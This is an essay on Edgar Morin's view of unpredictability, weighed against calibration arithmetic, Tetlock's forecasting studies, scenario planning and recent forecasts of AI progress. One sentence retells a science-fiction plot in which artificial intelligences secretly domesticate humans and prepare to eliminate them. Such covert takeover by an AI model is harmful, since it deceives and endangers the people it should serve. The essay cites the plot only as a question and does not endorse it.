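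The fall of the USSR, which Morin cited to CNRS News in 2020, surprised most experts, but at least two writers had forecast it. In 1969 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik wrote *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* and answered that it probably would not. He expected a war with China to break the country up between 1980 and 1985. He was wrong about the war and several years early, but he was right that the non-Russian republics would break away. In *La Chute finale* (1976), the French demographer Emmanuel Todd, then 25, also forecast a collapse, partly because Soviet infant mortality had started to rise, a sign of decay that most Kremlin specialists were not looking at.

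Correct predictions of the Soviet collapse are hard to weigh because people had been predicting the end of Soviet rule since 1917, and for some seventy years they were wrong. With enough predictions, someone was likely to be roughly right. The same problem affects Morin's list of surprises.

### What a list of surprises can prove

Suppose a forecaster studies 200 independent events and gives each a 5% chance. The expected number that happen is

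200 × 0.05 = 10.

The actual number will usually fall between about 4 and 16. The chance that none of them happens is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500, so a history with no surprises is far less likely than one with ten.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If ten of the 200 events occur, this forecaster is well calibrated. Someone could write a stirring and accurate essay about those ten and leave out the other 190, but the essay would not discredit the forecasts or raise the chance of a particular rescue above 5%.

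To show that experts underrate the improbable, Morin would have needed to count how many of the events they considered improbable happened. If experts had given each of 200 events a 5% chance and 40 had happened, readers would have good reason to treat their "5%" as closer to 20%. He never made this count. His examples show that improbable rescues are possible, which is all he claimed for them in his more careful moments, but they don't show how often to expect one.

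The arithmetic can also support Morin's hope. If any one of 14 independent developments could save the world, and each has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. But Morin's own theory makes this calculation hard to apply. He expected rescue from many local reforms that flow together like streams into a river, so a single success would not be enough. He also thought that the crises feed one another, which means they are not independent. If all 200 events in the forecaster's list depended on one cause, the expected number to occur would still be ten, but either all of them would happen or none would.

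Surprises can also be terrible, and Morin's "Who thought…?" questions of 1999 began with one, the Sarajevo assassination. An argument based only on how often surprises happen therefore supports fear about as well as hope.

### Forecasting disaster in an unpredictable world

Morin bases his hope on the unreliability of historical forecasts, so he cannot exempt his own forecast of disaster. He partly accepted this, since his hope depends on that forecast being wrong. But if such forecasts are unreliable, it is unclear why anyone should believe that disaster is probable.

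Morin's forecast was conditional, which gives him a decent reply to this objection, though he never presented it as one. He could call disaster probable without claiming to know whether people would change course. In Rabat he said that "si ce processus continue" ("if this process continues"), it can only lead to the abyss or to various catastrophes, which nobody can prophesy exactly. The BnF quotes a similar sentence, in which a chain of catastrophes seems probable unless people manage to change course.

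The reply has a limit, because Morin also called disaster probable without the "if". If D is disaster and C is the continuation of the present course, then

P(D) = P(D|C)P(C) + P(D|not C)P(not C).

To call disaster probable, Morin had to judge how likely people are to change course as well as where the present course leads. That is a forecast of history of the kind he distrusted. Suppose that disaster has a 90% chance if the world stays on course and a 20% chance if it changes. If the chance of staying on course is 80%, the total chance of disaster is 76%. If it is 30%, the total is 41%. Morin also did not say which trends must continue for the world to stay on course, or for how long. A process that feeds on itself does not always end in an explosion. An epidemic, for example, slows down as it runs out of people to infect.

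Morin also declined to say which disaster he expected, which makes his position more reasonable than it first appears. If ten independent disasters each have a 10% chance of happening this century, the chance of at least one is about 65%, even though any particular one will probably not happen. A person can therefore expect trouble without knowing its form, which was Morin's view of the pandemic. But this position has the same weakness as the maxim itself, since almost any large misfortune would seem to prove him right.

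### Resistance with or without hope

By January 2024 Morin was less hopeful. In his column for *Le Monde*, he wrote that not long ago people could envisage a change of course, but now "Il semble que ce soit trop tard" ("It seems to be too late"). He was thinking of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and of authoritarian governments that use computers to watch their populations. He granted that the improbable, and above all the unforeseen, could still happen, but he did not know whether the world's situation was merely desperate or truly hopeless.

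Morin concluded that people must turn to resistance, with or without hope. His model was the French Resistance, which began very modestly after the defeat of 1940, when nobody could foresee any reason for hope. He meant first a mental resistance to lies, hatred and collective frenzy, and then the protection of small communities and networks of solidarity.

This is a change from 2010, when he listed reasons to think rescue was at least possible. It also makes his advice easier to defend. Someone who hides a refugee because it is right does not need to know the odds of winning the war, so the advice still holds even if the Moscow story proves very little. However, "too late" is a bold forecast, even softened with "it seems", and it conflicts with Morin's view that nobody could forecast history.

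Morin also did not entirely give up on a change of course. In *L'heure d'une nouvelle résistance est venue* (2024), an interview Libération published three days before the second round of the French parliamentary election that July, he feared that the far-right Rassemblement National would install a new authoritarianism. He still thought a new political way could save France from it, and said the left had less than three years to work one out. The Rassemblement National came third in the election. In a Project Syndicate commentary the following year, Morin (2025) was still calling on people to regenerate ecosystems and transform the way they live on Earth.

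## What the view implies for forecasts of technology and civilization

Morin, Gonod and Paskua (2009) addressed *Manifeste pour la métamorphose du monde* to a group of artists who wanted to help transform the world. Writing in March, during the financial crisis, they described the Earth as a spaceship without a pilot. Its four engines are science, technology, the economy and profit, and nobody controls them. They called catastrophe "l'hypothèse la plus probable" ("the most probable hypothesis"). They considered it possible but improbable that people would learn to steer in time, and wrote that problems were so far growing much faster than societies reacted.

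The ship's course can still be easy to forecast without a pilot. A runaway train is easier to predict than one whose driver may brake. Morin's conditional forecast of disaster relies on this. Thierry de Montbrial (2014), founder of the French Institute of International Relations, made a similar comparison in *La prévision*, a paper on forecasting. He suggested treating the government of societies as a control problem, like those engineers solve when they guide a spacecraft.

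"Uncontrolled" is too strong a word for at least one of the engines, because governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries would have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, partly because most governments joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes.

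### Morin on transhumanism and artificial intelligence

In 1999 Morin retold the plot of *Hyperion*, a science-fiction saga by Dan Simmons in which artificial intelligences have domesticated humans without their noticing and are preparing to eliminate them. He used it to ask, rather than predict, whether the technical world will subjugate people or whether they can live in symbiosis with it. He also wrote that neither a supercomputer nor Laplace's demon could take in the accelerating processes of the planetary age.

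In his April 2020 interview with Truong, Morin called transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, a "folie euphorique" ("euphoric madness"). He said transhumanists predict that humans will become immortal and control everything through artificial intelligence. He thought this took two older myths to an extreme: that history makes progress necessary, and that humans can master nature and their own destiny. He accepted that medicine may delay death from ageing, but not that it could abolish fatal accidents or germs.

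This rules out literal immortality but little else. Suppose doctors abolished ageing and everyone's risk of death stayed at 1 in 2,000 per year, roughly that of a young adult in a rich country. Half of them would still be alive after nearly 1,400 years (2,000 × ln 2).

Morin's point about necessity is stronger, but it fits some transhumanists better than others. It fits the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who treats accelerating progress as a law. It fits the philosopher Nick Bostrom badly, because he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association but then spent much of his career on how advanced technology could destroy humanity. Believing that progress is inevitable doesn't guarantee bad forecasts either. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who chatted with it by text could not tell it from a person. In 2025 Cameron Jones and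 Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute chats, though Kurzweil's own bet on the forecast requires two-hour interviews.

In two articles of early 2024, Morin returned to technology without mentioning artificial intelligence, so any opinion about chatbots drawn from them is an inference. In his January column for *Le Monde*, he called scientific and technical progress the cause of the age's worst regressions. He wrote that it had made possible the organisation of Auschwitz, the atomic bomb and ever deadlier wars, and that the thirst for profit had turned it into an ecological crisis. In *La Repubblica* that February, Morin (2024) complained of the "robotisation" of behaviour, by which he meant that employers make workers act like machines. He added that everything that seemed impossible in history had become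 possible, for worse and for better. This seems at odds with his certainty in 2020 that people will never escape fatal accidents.

### Did the futurologies collapse?

Morin told Truong that the futurologies of the twentieth century had collapsed, meaning those that projected present currents onto the future. He complained that people still went on predicting 2025 and 2050 when they could not even understand 2020. He named no futurologist, but an obvious candidate is *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century.

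For "What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?" (2002), Richard Albright had a panel review Kahn and Wiener's hundred "very likely" innovations, and it judged that fewer than half had arrived on time. If "very likely" means a chance of about 85%, about 85 should have, so Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications succeeded, compared with fewer than half in other fields. The list includes two-way pocket phones and home computers, but also permanent undersea settlements and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

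Albright's explanation was that the technologies underlying computers and communications had improved steadily for decades, so forecasters could extend the trend. Morin blamed this same method for the collapse. Extending trends also worked for population. In 1958 United Nations demographers projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

Kahn and Wiener called their baseline projection "surprise-free" but warned that 33 years without surprises would be very surprising. Their warning is close to Morin's maxim "expect the unexpected", though it appears in one of the books he might have had in mind when he dismissed futurology.

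Morin also made forecasts by extending trends. In the 2009 manifesto, he and his colleagues wrote that in fifty years the world would have 9 billion people to feed, "sauf pandémie mondiale" ("barring a world pandemic"). The swine flu pandemic began within weeks, and Covid-19 followed a decade later. Neither had much effect on the forecast, which now looks low because UN demographers expect nearly 10 billion people by 2059. Morin was a little too modest in 2020 when he said he had not foreseen a viral catastrophe at all, since the manifesto had mentioned the possibility of a pandemic.

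Morin told Truong that digital life, including remote work, video calls and heavy use of the internet, would very probably keep spreading, and this forecast has held up well. According to surveys by José María Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, Americans worked about 7% of their paid days at home in 2019, about 60% in the spring of 2020 and more than a quarter in 2023. Morin mostly asked questions about politics and economics after the lockdown, such as whether to expect a boom or a depression. Albright's results suggest that he was right to be more confident about computers.

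### Experts, scores and time horizons

Political forecasts are closer to what Morin meant by history. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested them for about two decades from the mid-1980s for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to give probabilities for future events, and collected more than 82,000 forecasts. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

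The experts did barely better than someone who gave each answer an equal chance. Events that they had called impossible, or nearly so, happened about 15% of the time. Morin never made such a count, but it supports him because it shows that experts underrate the improbable. However, Tetlock also found that simple statistical rules that extended recent trends into the future, though poor at forecasting, did better than most of the experts.

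Tetlock measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result:

B = (1/N) Σ(fᵢ − oᵢ)².

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If an expert gives a 0% chance to events that happen 15% of the time, the average score on those events is 0.15. Saying 15% every time would lower it only to 0.1275. The difference is small, and it's the same whether the expert missed a cabinet reshuffle or a world war. A forecaster can therefore score well on average and still miss the few events that Morin cared about.

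Forecasts also become less accurate further into the future. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy had declined toward chance by about five years ahead. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team of several thousand volunteers in a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence agency. Most of the questions closed within a year. The best 2% of the volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead, which is impressive but still covers less than a year.

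Some slow-changing subjects can be forecast further ahead. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published scores for forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders.

Montbrial drew a related distinction after the Arab uprisings of 2010–11, when critics accused diplomats and forecasters of failing to see them coming. He thought that people could just about imagine such a turning point, but that trying to date it was futile, as it would be for the next great earthquake in Tokyo. Earthquake forecasts can still be useful without a date. A Japanese government committee puts the chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7 in the region at roughly 70% within thirty years, and engineers can design buildings with that risk in mind.

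### Two surprises about AI

Recent forecasts of artificial intelligence provide another test of Morin's view. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

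The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, and his forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was still far too low. He predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

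The evaluation group METR studied a more technical measure. Pretraining loss shows how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen, before developers train it further. Researchers usually relate the loss L to the computing power C used in training by a scaling law of roughly this form:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. If computing power grows by a steady percentage each year, the gap between L and E also shrinks by a steady percentage, so each year's improvement is smaller than the last. But METR (November 2026), in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss", found that the loss in OpenAI's figures had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

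Todd's examples are surprises of speed. Forecasters had identified the quantity and knew which way it was moving, but got the size or the date wrong. A scoring exercise can hardly find any other kind of surprise, because it covers only the questions forecasters were asked. METR's finding could be a surprise of kind if something new is now driving the improvement. Even then, one candidate, AI systems that speed up AI research, was suggested as early as 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion".

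These cases therefore give little support to Morin's claim that nobody can know the nature of what is coming, but more to his claim that well-informed people underrate the improbable. In a 2022 tournament that Tetlock helped run, superforecasters put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI models reached that standard in July 2025. But misses about AI are not independent, because they all stem from one fast-moving technology. They are also mostly in the same direction, so forecasters can learn from them.

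### Strategy, programme and wager

Morin's practical answer to uncertainty was to prefer strategies to programmes. A programme is a sequence of actions that people carry out without variation, and it works only while conditions stay stable. With a strategy, people start from a scenario, weigh what is certain, likely and unlikely, and revise their plans as they learn more. They may use short programmes along the way, and they may have to abandon the action altogether. Morin's example was NASA, whose controllers blow up a rocket that leaves its course.

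Planning for London's flood defences is a good example of a strategy in this sense. In 2012 Britain's Environment Agency adopted a plan for the Thames estuary that runs to 2100. It sets out several courses of action, and officials choose among them based on measurements of sea level and other indicators. In 2023 the agency moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

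Morin also wanted people to see every decision as a wager. He took the idea from Pascal, who argued that a person should bet on God because the possible gain is infinite and the stake is finite. Morin extended it to faith in a better world and to every ethical decision, but left out Pascal's calculation of odds and stakes. Without that calculation, the wager is mainly a willingness to act while knowing that one may lose. That is enough for moral choices such as resisting with or without hope, which Morin later called on people to do.

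Even a town that follows Morin's advice to prefer strategy needs a rough probability when it plans a sea wall. Suppose it can build a high wall for 100 million euros, or a low wall for 40 million that it can raise later for another 80 million. If p is the chance that it will need the higher wall, the flexible plan costs on average 40 + 80p million, ignoring interest. That is cheaper only if p is below 75%, so without a rough estimate of p, the town may pay too much for flexibility.

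### Enlightened catastrophism and scenario planning

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who trained as an engineer, took almost the opposite approach in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002, "For an enlightened catastrophism"). He thought that the main obstacle to preventing disaster is disbelief. People know that a disaster threatens them but don't believe it, because it seems impossible until it happens. Dupuy therefore proposed that they treat the disaster as their fixed future, and form a picture of it that they can believe and that frightens them enough to act.

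If people prevent the disaster, however, the picture of it was false. Dupuy answered that people should think of the disaster as certain unless an accident spares them. They then never feel quite safe, and keep working to prevent it.

Morin shared Dupuy's impatience with people who refuse to face possible catastrophes. In January 2024 he wrote that the word "catastrophism" wards off the evil and gives an illusory calm. But he kept the uncertainty that Dupuy wanted to set aside, and told Truong that "le pire n'est pas sûr" ("the worst is not certain"). Dupuy's method suits one well-known danger, such as nuclear war, but doesn't help against a disaster that nobody has imagined. Someone who treats ten disasters as certain also still doesn't know which to tackle first.

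Scenario planners work with several futures at once. In France, Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel were exploring several possible futures in the 1950s and 1960s, so not all twentieth-century futurologists were simply extending trends. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, had managers think through a future in which oil producers sharply raised their prices. Prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. Wack later credited the scenarios with helping Shell react, though this is an insider's account with no comparison group.

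Wack also separated uncertain events from those already on their way. He wrote that after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, people know a flood will reach the cities downstream some days later. Morin's archipelagos of certainty are much the same idea, but Wack gave managers a way to look for such certainties.

Tetlock found that when he asked experts to imagine many scenarios, they gave too much probability to too many of them, and the total rose above 100%. The most open-minded experts were the most prone to this. Expecting the unexpected can therefore make forecasts worse, at least if forecasters slightly raise the probability of every vivid possibility without lowering any others.

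### Ranking precautions

A mayor with ten million euros to spend could accept everything Morin wrote about uncertainty and still not know whether to buy flood walls, vaccines or back-up power. If a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of a loss L by Δp, its expected benefit per euro is

ΔpL/c.

Lowering the chance of a billion-euro flood from 2% to 1% saves an expected ten million euros, while lowering the chance of a five-billion-euro blackout from 0.1% to 0.05% saves an expected 2.5 million. "Expect the unexpected" contains no probabilities, so it gives no way to rank these two measures, and someone selling either one could use it as a justification.

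The best reply on Morin's behalf is that some choices don't need probabilities. Suppose the city can bolt its generators to a hospital basement or mount them on trailers for the same price. If the trailers are at least as useful in every emergency and more useful in some, the city should choose them whatever the odds. This supports having equipment and staff that can do several jobs, but the argument works only when one option is never worse than the other. The mayor still needs at least a rough idea of the odds to choose between a flood wall and a vaccine, because each is better in a different emergency.

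Planners can also estimate how much surprises will add to a project's cost without knowing what those surprises will be. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects, and found that rail projects had cost about 45% more than planned on average. Two years later, the British Department for Transport began asking planners to add an allowance based on records of this kind. A planner who adds 45% to a rail budget allows for a strike, a flooded tunnel or a Roman cemetery without having to predict which will occur. Flyvbjerg could calculate the figure because people have built many railways, but there is no such record for Morin's spaceship, because humanity has had only one.
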